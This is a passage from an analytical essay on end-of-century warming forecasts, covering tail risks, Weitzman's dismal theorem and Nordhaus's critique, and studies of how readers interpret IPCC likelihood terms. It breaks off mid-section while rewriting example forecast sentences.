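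The 1.8–3.6°C range spans group results, so it is narrower than a 5–95% range would be. "Nearly half" is a share of runs, and it would change if the researchers had drawn the settings from different ranges. Observations only partly constrain the strength of these feedbacks, such as how responsive governments will be in 2070. I would not put much weight on the 2.3°C by itself. The more useful finding is that public perception of climate change, the future cost of clean technology and the responsiveness of political institutions explained much of the difference between paths. Carbon Brief's *How to model society's response to climate change* concludes more broadly that society has moved away from paths to 4–5°C but that the Paris goals are still mostly out of reach.

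### Comparing the forecasts

| Forecast | Where the odds on emissions come from | Can policy change? | Median, 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues, 2009 | Estimates without climate policy | No | up to 5.1°C | |
| Raftery and colleagues, 2017 | Trends, 1960–2010 | At the historical pace | 3.2°C | 2.0–4.9°C |
| Liu and Raftery, 2021 | Trends to 2015 | At the historical pace | 2.8°C | 2.1–3.9°C |
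| Moore and colleagues, 2022 | Simulated opinion and policy | Yes | 2.3°C (largest group) | 1.8–3.6°C (span of groups) |
| Sarofim and colleagues, 2024 | Experts | Yes | 2.8°C | 1.7–4.2°C |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2025 | Trends to 2024 | At the recent pace | 2.4°C | 1.7–3.2°C |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Same as 2025, with a warmer climate response | At the recent pace | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.3°C |

Reason's *The Scariest Predictions in the New U.N. Climate Report* reported in 2021 that Roger Pielke Jr., Matthew Burgess and Justin Ritchie had picked out the published scenarios they judged most plausible. They found that 71% of these gave 2–3°C of warming, with a median of 2.2°C. The 71% is a share of scenarios, not a probability, so the estimate does not belong in the table.

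The 2.8°C from experts and the 2.4°C from trends differ mostly because of different estimates of how the climate responds to emissions, not because of the emissions themselves. The two medians in the 2026 paper imply about 2,150 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2025 to 2100, since 0.28°C ÷ 0.13°C is 2.15. The median RFF path has 2,490 billion tonnes from 2020, or roughly 2,300 from 2025. (Sarofim and colleagues label the 2,490 as carbon, but it fits their comparisons only as CO2.) The gap in warming shrinks to about 0.1°C when the trend forecast uses the higher warming per tonne.

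The forecasts disagree far more about the spread than about the median. A log-normal curve fitted to the upper half of Sarofim and colleagues' distribution gives about a 39% chance of passing 3°C, while Jiang and colleagues' 2025 figure is 9%, although the two medians are only 0.4°C apart. The choice of forecast therefore matters to anyone judging whether 3°C is a serious risk. I lean towards the wider one because the narrow range for emissions has already failed to hold for even a decade.

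All of these forecasts predate the release of the CMIP7 emissions data in September 2026, and none of them weights the seven scenarios, but they can serve as a rough check on the invented weights used earlier. Weights of 20% for Low, 60% for Medium and 20% for High gave a median of 2.8°C and a range of 1.5–4.0°C, very close to the result from experts. The more optimistic weights of 50%, 45% and 5% gave a median of 2.4°C, the same as the 2025 trend forecast, but with a wider range.

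### What climate scientists expect

Climate scientists are more pessimistic. In a 2024 survey of IPCC authors by Seth Wynes and colleagues, which Hausfather cites, 58% put the chance of reaching 3°C by 2100 at 50% or more. So most respondents' answers imply a median of at least 3°C, higher than every forecast in the table since 2017.

Hausfather reads this as scepticism that governments will achieve even the central current-policy outcome. Some respondents may instead have come to see very high emissions as the default. IPCC authors also include many specialists in ice, rainfall or ecosystems who have no particular expertise in energy or politics. The survey is decent evidence of what climate scientists believe, but weaker evidence about emissions in 2080. Still, it suggests that many people who know the field would consider a 9% chance of passing 3°C far too low.

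### How independent are the medians?

Several methods give medians of 2.4–2.8°C, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The 2025 trend forecast takes its warming per tonne from the IPCC assessment, and Sarofim and colleagues used a version of FaIR tuned to the same assessment, so an error in the assessment would shift both medians.

The emissions work overlaps too. Raftery is a co-author of the RFF projections, and Jiang and colleagues mention that researchers have used their group's approach to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is also why RFF made its projections. The experts' judgments and the statistical model also draw on the same recent history, in which coal use flattened and solar power became cheap. If those trends reversed, both forecasts would be less accurate.

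Asking people and extrapolating data can go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them is still some evidence. The median emissions were within about 10% of each other, which supports a central estimate somewhere between 2.4°C and 2.8°C. The agreement is much weaker evidence for any particular range around that estimate.

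## How should the upper and lower tails be read?

The forecasts agree fairly well about the middle of the distribution and much less about its tails, the unlikely outcomes at either end. A tail probability such as "a 3% chance of 4°C" is hard to interpret without knowing which emissions path and end year it assumes, because either can change the probability many times over.

### Odds of high warming

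Hausfather counted how many of the 841 FaIR runs pass each level of warming. Earth system models have only begun to run the new scenarios and may give different odds.

| | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for passing 2°C | around 2050 | 2040s |
| Median date for passing 3°C | around 2110 | 2080s |
| Chance of 4°C by 2100 | about 3% | about 14% |
| Chance of 4°C by 2150 | about 25% | about 60% |
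| Chance of 4°C later | about 50% if emissions continue | about 95% by 2300 |

(The 14% comes from the log-normal curve used earlier, and the other figures from Hausfather.)

Under the Medium scenario, the chance of 4°C of warming is about eight times higher in 2150 than in 2100, although policies and physics stay the same. In this scenario the world still emits 34 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100, and another fifty years at that rate would add 1,700 billion tonnes. That would cause about 0.8°C of further warming, using the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne. The later date matters to people who plan cities or dykes, because a child born in 2080 would be seventy in 2150.

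The new top scenario, High, has a lower median in 2100 than the old top scenarios, but more than half of its runs pass 4°C by 2150, and about 20% reach 5°C by then. Lowering the top scenario has mostly postponed very high warming, at least if governments roll back their policies and never change course.

### The cool end

Very Low is the most optimistic of the seven scenarios, yet warming under it has about a 90% chance of peaking above 1.5°C and about a 30% chance of peaking above 2°C. A log-normal curve fitted to its range for 2100 gives about a 20% chance of being above 2°C in that year. So roughly one run in ten goes above 2°C and comes back down by 2100, and a figure for 2100 doesn't count those runs as exceeding 2°C.

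The return depends on people removing CO2 from the air by planting forests, storing carbon in soils, or using engineered methods such as machines that filter it out. Hausfather adds up the removal in each scenario between 2024 and 2150. Very Low was designed to need little removal but still includes 655 billion tonnes. Low includes 1,360 billion tonnes, and Low-to-Negative includes 2,360 billion, equal to about sixty years of emissions at today's rate.

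A rough estimate based on warming per tonne is that, if the removal never happens, the world would be warmer in 2150 by about 0.3°C in Very Low, 0.6°C in Low and 1.1°C in Low-to-Negative. This estimate assumes that warming rises in proportion to total CO2 emissions, which is less certain when emissions are negative. None of the 5–95% ranges includes the risk that removal fails, because every run of a scenario assumes that it succeeds. Many of the engineered methods are still at an early stage. In Low, the world would pump about 800 billion tonnes of CO2 underground by 2150, which would take an industry that handles a greater mass of CO2 than today's oil industry does of oil.

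Warming could also be low if the climate responds less to emissions than expected, but that alone would have a limited effect. The table gives the chance of warming below 2°C in 2100, again from log-normal curves.

| Scenario | Chance of less than 2°C in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Very Low | about 80% |
| Low | about 67% |
| Medium-to-Low | about 25% |
| Medium | about 2% |
| High | well under 1% |

Even at the 5th percentile, where the climate responds weakly, the Medium scenario warms by 2.2°C. With illustrative weights of 20% for Low, 60% for Medium and 20% for High, the overall chance of staying below 2°C is about 15%, and nine-tenths of that chance comes from Low. Ordinary emissions can produce severe warming if the climate responds strongly, but staying below 2°C almost certainly requires deep emissions cuts. Staying below 1.5°C also requires a weak climate response.

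### What the percentages leave out

Three per cent of 841 runs is about 25, and one per cent is about eight. The counting error from so few runs is probably the smallest problem. All the runs use the same equations, so if the real climate works in a way these cannot represent, more runs will not reveal it. PBL thinks recent temperatures, which rose faster than expected, are a reason not to dismiss warming above 4°C.

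Some parts of the Earth system, called tipping elements, may change abruptly or irreversibly once warming passes a threshold. Examples include the large ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation, the monsoons and the Amazon forest. FaIR calculates a global average temperature and does not simulate a forest turning into grassland. Such a change could do great harm even if it barely altered the global average.

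*State transitions in land-vegetation systems emerge at Paris Agreement warming levels* (2026) describes a search for abrupt changes in land and vegetation in the CMIP6 simulations. Many appeared under the two highest scenarios, SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5, but they did not begin earlier there. The changes began late in the historical simulations or early in the scenarios, when all five scenarios were still similar, but usually only the two highest kept warming long enough for the changes to finish. Under lower emissions, the changes stayed incomplete or the search did not detect them.

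The finding supports cutting emissions, since less warming leaves more of these changes unfinished. It also suggests that projections ending in 2100 could miss some of them, because a scenario such as Medium is still warming then and might complete them in the next century. But the finding describes model behavior, and the CMIP6 set includes the hot models.

The last omission is damage from warming, which Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately left out of the emissions scenarios. Nobody knows which way including it would shift the tails. Severe damage could shrink economies and their emissions, or it could leave countries too poor and prone to conflict to replace their coal plants. Governments might also respond by cutting emissions faster, though the ocean's slow response limits how much late cuts can achieve.

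### Storylines beyond the 95th percentile

A planner may need to know what happens in the tail even if nobody can say how likely it is. The IPCC calls an outcome "low-likelihood, high-impact" if its probability is low or not well known but its consequences would be serious. It counts a climate sensitivity outside the very likely range of 2–5°C as a low-likelihood outcome.

For such cases, the IPCC's 2021 report has high-warming storylines, each describing one particular future without a precise probability. To build them, the IPCC took the average map of warming across the CMIP6 models and scaled it first to the best estimate for a scenario, then to the top of the very likely range. For comparison, it also averaged the five models that warmed by about as much as the top of that range. For the very-high-warming storyline, it averaged the few models that warm by more than the very likely range.

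The IPCC gives warming in the storylines relative to 1995–2014, so adding the usual 0.85°C gives warming since 1850–1900. For SSP5-8.5, this raises the best estimate from 3.5°C to about 4.4°C and the high storyline from 4.8°C to about 5.7°C. For the low-emissions SSP1-2.6, the best estimate becomes about 1.8°C and the high storyline about 2.4°C.

The second pair is more useful now that few people expect emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5. It shows that governments could cut emissions sharply and still face 2.4°C of warming. A water manager can also do more with a storyline's map of a world 2.4°C warmer than with the statement that such warming has a 5% chance.

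The very-high-warming storylines need more care because they depend on whichever models simulate the most warming. For SSP1-2.6 there are four such models, of which two are versions of Britain's HadGEM3 and the other two share much of its atmosphere model. Their average therefore shows what one family of models simulates and does not indicate how likely such warming is.

### Weitzman's fat tail

Storylines do not determine how much weight a rare disaster should have in a decision. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that it could outweigh everything else. His 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, goes from the evidence on climate sensitivity to a theorem about cost-benefit analysis.

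The IPCC's 2007 report cited 22 studies of climate sensitivity. Weitzman averaged their 95th percentiles and got 7°C, and judged from the same studies that there was about a 1% chance of more than 10°C. To account for greenhouse gases that warming would release from permafrost and soils, he used an estimate from ice cores to add 0.067 to the total feedback *f* in the formula 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*). This raised the 7°C sensitivity to 11.5°C, as *f* rose from 0.83 to 0.90, and the 10°C sensitivity to 22.6°C. He rounded these to what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" of a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, about two centuries after a doubling of greenhouse gases.

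The theorem doesn't depend on those numbers. If future losses follow a bell curve and analysts know its width, extreme losses are extremely rare. But analysts have to estimate the width from limited evidence, and it might be larger than they think. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails. With a modest amount of evidence (ten degrees of freedom), the chance of a result more than five widths below the average is about 1 in 3,700, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million for a bell curve of known width.

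Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Under the common assumption that Weitzman used in his examples, the value of an extra dollar quadruples each time consumption halves. With a fat tail, the probability of losses that large also falls with each halving, but by a smaller and smaller proportion. Eventually the value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the sum of value times probability over all possible losses has no limit. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should give up almost anything today to have a little more in the future.

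Weitzman did not take it literally. He added a minimum level of consumption to the model, based on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, or here, of the end of civilisation. The answer then depends on that minimum. In his example, a society that values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If it values its survival at 100 times consumption, which is closer to ordinary estimates of the value of a human life, the same formula gives 33%, and nobody knows which valuation is right.

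### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus replied to Weitzman at least twice. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He went through those conditions one at a time in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

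The theorem assumes that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus pointed out that a society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, no matter how small the chance of impact. Real societies accept small risks of disaster. Pindyck made the same objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* and argued that limiting the value of an extra dollar changes the conclusion that society should sacrifice nearly all its income.

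Nordhaus also objected to how Weitzman obtained his 7°C. Studies that are at least partly independent should together narrow the uncertainty, but averaging their upper limits loses this benefit. If one study has ten measurements and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits gives a range more than ten times too wide, because it weights both studies equally. This is a strong objection, though it would be stronger if the 22 studies had not shared so much data.

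Nordhaus estimated climate sensitivity from 400,000 years of temperature and CO2 data from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica. Warming also releases CO2, so the relationship between the two overstates how much warming CO2 causes. He therefore treated the result, 10.8°C, as an upper limit and suggested cutting the distribution off at about 12°C. Weitzman had already answered this kind of argument. He wrote that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows the damage at 10°C, so the uncertainty about welfare is still practically unlimited.

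Last, Nordhaus looked at how often economies collapse. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods. The distribution of these collapses had a fat tail, but he judged it not fat enough for the theorem to apply at usual levels of risk aversion. With a tail exponent of 3, he estimated that risk aversion would have to be at least 4, compared with the usual value of about 2.

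That margin looks too generous. He seems to have applied a condition written for one form of the distribution to exponents estimated from another, and correcting for this lowers the threshold from 4 to 3. For the fattest tails he found, with exponents near 2.3, the threshold would be 2.3, not far from 2. A larger weakness is that sixty years of national disasters include no global one. When Liberia's economy collapsed, the rest of the world could still trade with it and send aid.

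Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", meaning a case where the best policy never settles however far into the tail an analyst looks. He still thought tails could matter a great deal. A decade later, Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem in three economic models of climate change. The results from two models did not support it. Those from the third did at low discount rates, which give a lot of weight to the distant future. A pooled analysis of published estimates could not reject the theorem.

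Timing is another reason for doubt. Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman point out that the ocean warms slowly, which delays the highest temperatures the most. How much the tail should matter therefore depends on how growth, warming and damage develop together over time, but Weitzman's model had only two dates, the present and about two centuries later. Weitzman himself noted that very high temperatures would probably arrive late, if at all.

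The infinite result has not held up as a guide to policy, but the warning that ignoring the tail can make an analysis badly wrong still stands. Analysts can check for this by extending the analysis further into the tail and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Damage at the median and expected damage

The Medium scenario can serve for that check. Its median of 2.9°C and 95th percentile of 3.9°C fit a log-normal curve whose logarithm has a standard deviation σ of about 0.18. If damage grows with the *n*th power of warming, then

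expected damage ÷ damage at the median = e^(*n*²σ²/2).

For *n* = 2 the exponent is 4 × 0.0324 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.065, and the ratio is 1.07. The table's last two columns show how much of the expected damage comes from the hottest outcomes.

| Damage grows with | Expected damage above damage at the median | Share from the hottest 5% | Share from the hottest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| the square of warming | 7% | 10% | 2–3% |
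| the fourth power | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| the sixth power | 79% | 29% | 11% |

If damage rises with the square of warming, an analyst can nearly ignore the tail and work with the median. If it rises with the sixth power, the median misses almost half of the expected damage. Expected damage still converges, because the hottest 0.1% of outcomes contribute only about 2% of it. The tail therefore matters a good deal, but it doesn't dominate expected damage as it does in Weitzman's theorem.

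The percentages fall slightly, to about 6% and 72%, if the curve must also fit the lower end of Medium's range. They rise a lot once uncertainty about emissions is included. With the distribution that Sarofim and colleagues found, which has a median of 2.8°C and a 95th percentile of 4.2°C, expected damage is about three times the damage at the median if damage grows with the sixth power of warming, but only about a tenth higher if it grows with the square.

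So the power to which the damage formula raises warming matters more than the exact shape of the tail, and evidence about that power is poor. Weitzman complained that economists used the square only because it was familiar. A typical formula using the square, set to give a 2% loss at 3°C, implies that warming of 10°C would reduce consumption by only 19%. Weitzman thought that such heat would "effectively destroy planet Earth as we know it". He preferred an exponential version, but with the same starting point it raises the loss at 10°C only to 20%. If damage instead grew with the sixth power of warming, from the same 2% at 3°C, it would reach 100% of consumption at about 6°C.

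Nordhaus agreed that the evidence was thin. In 2010 he noted that most impact estimates covered rich countries and warming of up to 2.5°C, with few studies of higher warming.

### Has extreme warming become less likely?

In their 2015 book *Climate Shock*, Gernot Wagner and Weitzman put the chance of more than 6°C of warming at 11% if governments kept the policies of the time. Estimates of that chance are now far lower, because expected emissions have fallen and the upper tail of climate sensitivity is thinner. In 2013 the IPCC thought there was up to a 10% chance that sensitivity was above 6°C. In 2021 it put the chance that sensitivity was above 5°C at about 5%.

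With both changes, the chance of passing 6°C by 2100 is well below 1% on an emissions path close to current policies. Weitzman's own method also gives a milder result with newer numbers. Adding 0.067 to the feedback that corresponds to a sensitivity of 5°C gives a 95th percentile of about 7°C, compared with his 11.5°C.

The chance of more than 6°C of warming has almost certainly fallen, but it is unclear by how much. Wagner and Weitzman's 11% was for eventual warming with greenhouse gases held at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of CO2. With the IPCC's 2021 range for climate sensitivity, a log-normal curve still gives about a 9% chance of more than 6°C at that concentration, because the tail is thinner but the central value is higher than the one they used. Better evidence on sensitivity therefore does little by itself to explain the fall from 11% to less than 1%, which comes mainly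 from lower emissions and from counting warming only up to 2100.

Measuring warming only to 2100 is partly fair, because the ocean would draw concentrations down from 700 parts per million over the following centuries if emissions stopped. But emissions continue past 2100 in the Medium scenario, and in the High scenario one run in five reaches 5°C by 2150. A small probability of 6°C *this century, on current policies* is a poor guide to what happens if governments weaken those policies or if emissions continue afterwards.

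Some of the fall also comes from correcting old estimates, which overstated the upper tail. Nordhaus criticized the averaged percentiles in 2010, and RCP8.5 was never a likely path. The fall is therefore less reassuring for people who already doubted the 11% in 2015.

The more important objection is that a 6°C threshold matters only if catastrophe begins there, and some people worry more about what 2–4°C could do to a fragile world economy. In 2021 the British policy institute Chatham House reported an estimate that, in the 2040s, the four largest maize-producing countries would have about a 6% chance each year of all losing more than a tenth of their crop at once. The chance of this happening at least once in ten years is a little under 50%. Past harvest losses of that size led to high prices and riots but not to collapse, and farmers can irrigate, switch crops or plant more land. Still,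 models are a poor guide to how such shocks would spread through trade and politics. If 2–4°C of warming can set off a disaster, most of the risk lies in the middle of the distribution, because most of the probability is there.

### Choosing a percentile for a decision

No single percentile suits everyone, because overestimating warming and underestimating it have different consequences. The table lists some decisions and the figures that seem most useful for each.

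| Decision | Useful figure |
|---|---|
| Judging whether current policies meet a temperature goal | Median for current policies, or the level with a two-in-three chance if the goal is a limit |
| Weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided | The whole distribution, weighted by damage |
| Building something that people can enlarge later | Median, plus a check that the enlarged version would cope with the 95th percentile |
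| Building something permanent whose failure would kill people | 95th percentile of a high scenario or a high-warming storyline, continued past 2100 |
| Finding the measures that are needed in any case | 5th percentile |

With the 20/60/20 weights, the 5th percentile for 2100 is about 1.5°C, slightly above the present 1.37°C. Any measure that already pays off at 1.5°C is therefore a safe investment, whatever the owner believes about climate policy. The lower tail is much less useful as a reason to delay, because it holds only a small part of the probability and most of that depends on deep emission cuts.

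The Netherlands uses different scenarios for different decisions. The new global scenarios have a lower top and a higher bottom than the previous set, but PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, sees no reason to narrow the national range to match. It still considers the upper and lower bounds of the national scenarios, produced by the Dutch meteorological institute KNMI, a sound basis for adapting towns and landscapes. Its separate outlook for Dutch energy and emissions is based on current policy instead. The new scenarios do not affect the goal of climate neutrality by 2050, which comes from the Paris Agreement and European policy.

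PBL defends the upper bound by arguing that expected warming under High is about 3.5°C and that a sensitive climate could "easily" push it past 4°C. "Easily" is a bit strong for a chance of about one in seven, which applies only if the world follows High. With the 20/60/20 weights, the chance by 2100 is closer to one in twenty. That is still high for a country that builds dykes, and the sea will keep rising after 2100. Keeping the upper bound costs little until someone has to build for it. PBL expects the national scenarios to be reviewed after the next IPCC reports.

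## How do people read a range, and how can forecasters word it?

Many planners never choose a percentile. Gavin Schmidt complains that banks, consultants and adaptation planners have treated scenarios as predictions. CMIP is the only serious source of global climate projections, so people use its results for many purposes that nobody imagined in 2007. In one mundane case of misuse, ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, still relies on a 2008 projection of the sun's output that did not match the actual output.

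Part of the trouble people have reading ranges comes from wording, which psychologists have tested. Their participants were mostly students and online volunteers reading short forecasts, so the results are better evidence about first impressions than about how a bank's risk analyst uses a dataset.

### What "likely" means to readers

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. One group saw only the words, and another could also consult the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each probability term. The table compares the median answers of the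 first two groups with those of the last two.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer, words only in the text | Median answer, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers gave all four terms probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions do. The effect was stronger when the text left out the numbers, and the median answer was then the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The IPCC's table of definitions helped only slightly, raising the share of readers' ranges that lay wholly within the official limits from 6% to 14%. Putting the numbers in the text worked better, but still left 41% of best estimates outside the limits, down from 53%.

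Readers may understand the low-probability terms better than these results suggest. To balance the design, the researchers changed "likely" to "unlikely" in four sentences, and three of those now contain a double negative, such as a claim that it is "unlikely that there has not been" significant warming, which could easily have confused readers. However, answers did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term, and later tests in 24 countries and 17 languages also found that answers drifted towards 50%.

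A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. If such a reader saw that warming under the Medium scenario is "very likely" to be 2.2–3.9°C, they would put the chance of warming outside that range at more than 30%, when the intended figure is 10%.

Printing "very likely (90%)" is therefore an easy improvement. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to go further and let its authors narrow the numbers where the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". The 2009 experiment supports this, because readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower answers, and those answers fitted the IPCC's definitions more often (39% of the time, against 22%).

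### "Could" and "unlikely"

A forecaster who writes "warming could reach 4.4°C" usually means that 4.4°C is near the top of the range. Readers understand this, but they also think the outcome is fairly probable. In five experiments with graphs and statements about future warming and sea level, Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found that people use "can" for the highest values in a distribution, however improbable, yet believe that what "can" happen has a substantial likelihood. "Could", "may" and "possible" had the same effect, in Norwegian and in English.

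Saying "can" also protects forecasters from seeming wrong when the outcome exceeds their range. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) told 195 Norwegian students that experts expected a lake to rise by 20–60 cm. Asked to complete "the water level can rise by … cm", 79% wrote 60. After learning that the lake had risen by 70 cm, the students still rated the "can" forecast as fairly accurate.

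An older experiment that Teigen (2025) described in a lecture suggests the same. One forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another said this was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster meant the higher probability. But when a second group heard that the price had reached $20, two-thirds judged the first forecaster more right. Forecasters who say "could" get credit if the event happens and little blame if it doesn't, which may be one reason headline writers use the word so often.

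"Unlikely" has the opposite fault. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants in total. In one, 802 UK residents each read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about 3°C of warming.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who focused on the event happening |
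|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| "There is a small probability" that it will | 59 | 75% |
| "There is a 10–33% probability" that it will | 62 | 79% |
| "It is likely" that it will not | 40 | 39% |

All four wordings describe roughly the same odds. "Unlikely" drew attention to reasons why the event would not happen, and it made the scientists seem divided. In another experiment, with 481 people, 60% completed an "unlikely" statement with a sea-level rise that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". So a reader told that 4°C is "unlikely" may think that no model projects it.

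The case for changing the IPCC's vocabulary has limits. Readers of the four versions were equally concerned about climate change, and the effect on perceived agreement shrank or vanished when the projected warming was higher than readers expected, as it often is in the upper tail. But the percentage did at least as well as any phrase, so a writer who has a number should use it.

### Wide ranges and hard edges

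A wider range is more likely to contain the actual warming, but readers tend to take it as a sign of ignorance. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019), 923 students and online workers compared forecasts from two fictional teams, such as 1.1–6.4°C and 2.2–5.4°C. Most said the narrow forecast conveyed more certainty. Only about 40% said the wide one was more certain to be correct, although it contains the narrow one and so cannot be less likely to be right.

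The forecasts in both questions came without probabilities, and adding them seems to reverse people's judgment of which expert is more certain. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle showed 250 Americans a volcano forecast in which neither expert gave a probability, and 88% thought the expert with the narrow range was more certain. They showed another 248 Americans a flood forecast in which the narrow range had a 50% probability and the wide range had 90%, and 87% thought the expert with the wide range was more certain. The stories also differed, but the percentages probably caused a reversal that large.

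Readers also treat the ends of a range as the border between right and wrong, even when given percentages. In the flood experiment, the narrow forecast was 4–7 km and the wide one 2–9 km, and the water then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all outside the narrow range. Readers rated the wide forecast 6.1 out of 7 for correctness and the narrow one 3.2, even though a 50% range should miss half the time. In another experiment, readers gave a forecast of 20–60 cm nearly the same rating whether the rise was 40, 50 or 60 cm, but a much lower one when it was 70 cm. If warming under the Medium scenario ended up at 4.0°C, people would probably call the range of 2.2–3.9°C wrong.

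People also differ in how they think likelihood is spread across a range. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found wide variation across three studies. Numerate readers were more likely to imagine something like a bell curve, as were readers who saw a best estimate alongside the range. *Seeing what you want to see* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found that people's worldviews affect how they interpret the spread of likelihood in an ambiguous range, even after accounting for numeracy and intelligence. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Given only "1.1–4.4°C", one reader may therefore think mostly of the bottom and another mostly of the top.

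Løhre and colleagues suggest giving two ranges, a narrow one to inform and a wide one to be safe. For the Medium scenario, a log-normal curve gives a 50% chance of 2.6–3.3°C of warming, and Hausfather's runs give a 90% chance of 2.2–3.9°C. People would likely judge the narrow range alone as harshly as the 50% flood forecast. Stating both ranges with their percentages takes more words, which seems worthwhile in a report but probably not in a headline.

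### Was the IPCC "28% wrong"?

Pielke once claimed on his blog that 28% of the findings in the IPCC's 2007 assessment were incorrect. He got this figure by averaging the lowest probability each likelihood term allows, such as 90% for "very likely", across the report's statements. The average was 72%, which left 28%.

Another blogger replied with the example of a fair die. Someone who says the die is "likely" to land on one to five is right, even if it then lands on six. Forecasts are *calibrated* if they come true as often as their stated probabilities imply. If the IPCC makes ten "very likely" statements, each with a probability of exactly 90%, about nine should come true. If all ten came true again and again, the IPCC would have been too cautious.

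Pielke objected that this would make the IPCC impossible to test, and compared it with a weather forecaster whose 360 forecasts of an 80% chance of rain can be checked against the weather. That checks calibration, so the two sides agreed about the arithmetic. They disagreed about whether to call a well-judged 90% forecast "incorrect" when the event doesn't happen, and "incorrect" is the wrong word. By Pielke's count, a report could become more correct just by claiming more certainty. The count also depends on phrasing. "Very likely to exceed 2°C" would score at least 90%, while "very unlikely to stay below 2°C", which means the same, would score at most 10%.

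The 28% was too high even as an expected share of misses, because the true probability behind a "very likely" statement can be anywhere from 90% to 100%. If the statements depend on one another, the expected share of misses stays the same and the spread around it grows, contrary to Pielke's argument that the share rises. Climate projections depend heavily on one another. If the climate is more sensitive than scientists think, many of their ranges will be too low together.

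Calibration is hard to check for 2100 because the year will happen only once and on only one emissions path. Because the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently, Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, reads the likelihood terms as describing only how compatible the evidence is with a claim. On that reading, nothing guarantees that nine in ten "very likely" statements will come true, though a planner has little choice but to assume they will.

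The flood experiment suggests that much of the public uses "incorrect" the way Pielke does. A forecaster can prepare readers by saying in advance how often to expect a miss, for example "one time in twenty, warming would be higher than this".

### What a warming figure should state

Each row of the table shows how far a figure can shift if a writer leaves one item out.

| Item | Example | Size of the difference |
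|---|---|---|
| Emissions condition | "if policies stay as they were in 2025" | Medians for 2100 run from 1.6°C to 3.3°C across the seven new scenarios |
| Percentile | "with an even chance of more" | UNEP's current-policy result is 2.8°C at the 66% level but about 2.6°C as a median |
| Period | "in 2100" or "averaged over 2081–2100" | 4.7°C or 4.2°C for SSP5-8.5 in the same model |
| Reference level | "above the 1850–1900 average" | 0.85°C less if the starting point is 1995–2014 |
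| Horizon | "and still rising in 2100" | Under Medium, the chance of 4°C is about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150 |
| Omissions | "assuming that people remove this much CO2" | About 1.1°C more in 2150 if the removal in Low-to-Negative never happens |

Writers most often forget the last two. In a comment under Schmidt's article, a reader named Dean Rovang argued that stopping at 2100 makes climate change look like a problem of this century only, and that headline temperatures for the low scenarios hide how much those scenarios rely on removing CO2. Rovang thought both choices were defensible among modellers, and blamed the way the results are explained to everyone else.

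A global average also leaves out what happens in particular places. Tandon (2026), in *Limiting global warming to 2C would not 'rule out' extreme impacts*, reports on a study of hazards such as drought in the regions that grow much of the world's food. The worst model projections for a world 2°C warmer were often more severe than the average projection for 3°C or 4°C. Readers may therefore underestimate the risks at 2°C even if the forecaster carefully states the percentile of the temperature.

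A headline is too short for all six items. It should keep the emissions condition and the percentile, because without them a reader cannot tell a projection from a forecast or a tail from a best estimate. The rest can go in the next sentence or a caption.

### Three sentences rewritten

For the top of the range, a typical sentence is:

> The world could warm by 4.4°C by 2100.

This hides two conditions, very high emissions and a strong climate response, behind a verb that makes the result sound fairly probable. A better version is:

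> If governments roll back their climate policies and emissions follow the High scenario, the central estimate for 2100 is 3.3°C above the 1850–1900 average, with a 5% chance of more than 4.4°C. Temperatures would still be rising in 2100.

The bottom of the range produces sentences such as:

> Warming may be as little as 1.1°C by the end of the century.

Human-induced warming had already reached 1.37°C in 2025, so this describes a world that has cooled. The conditions for it are demanding:

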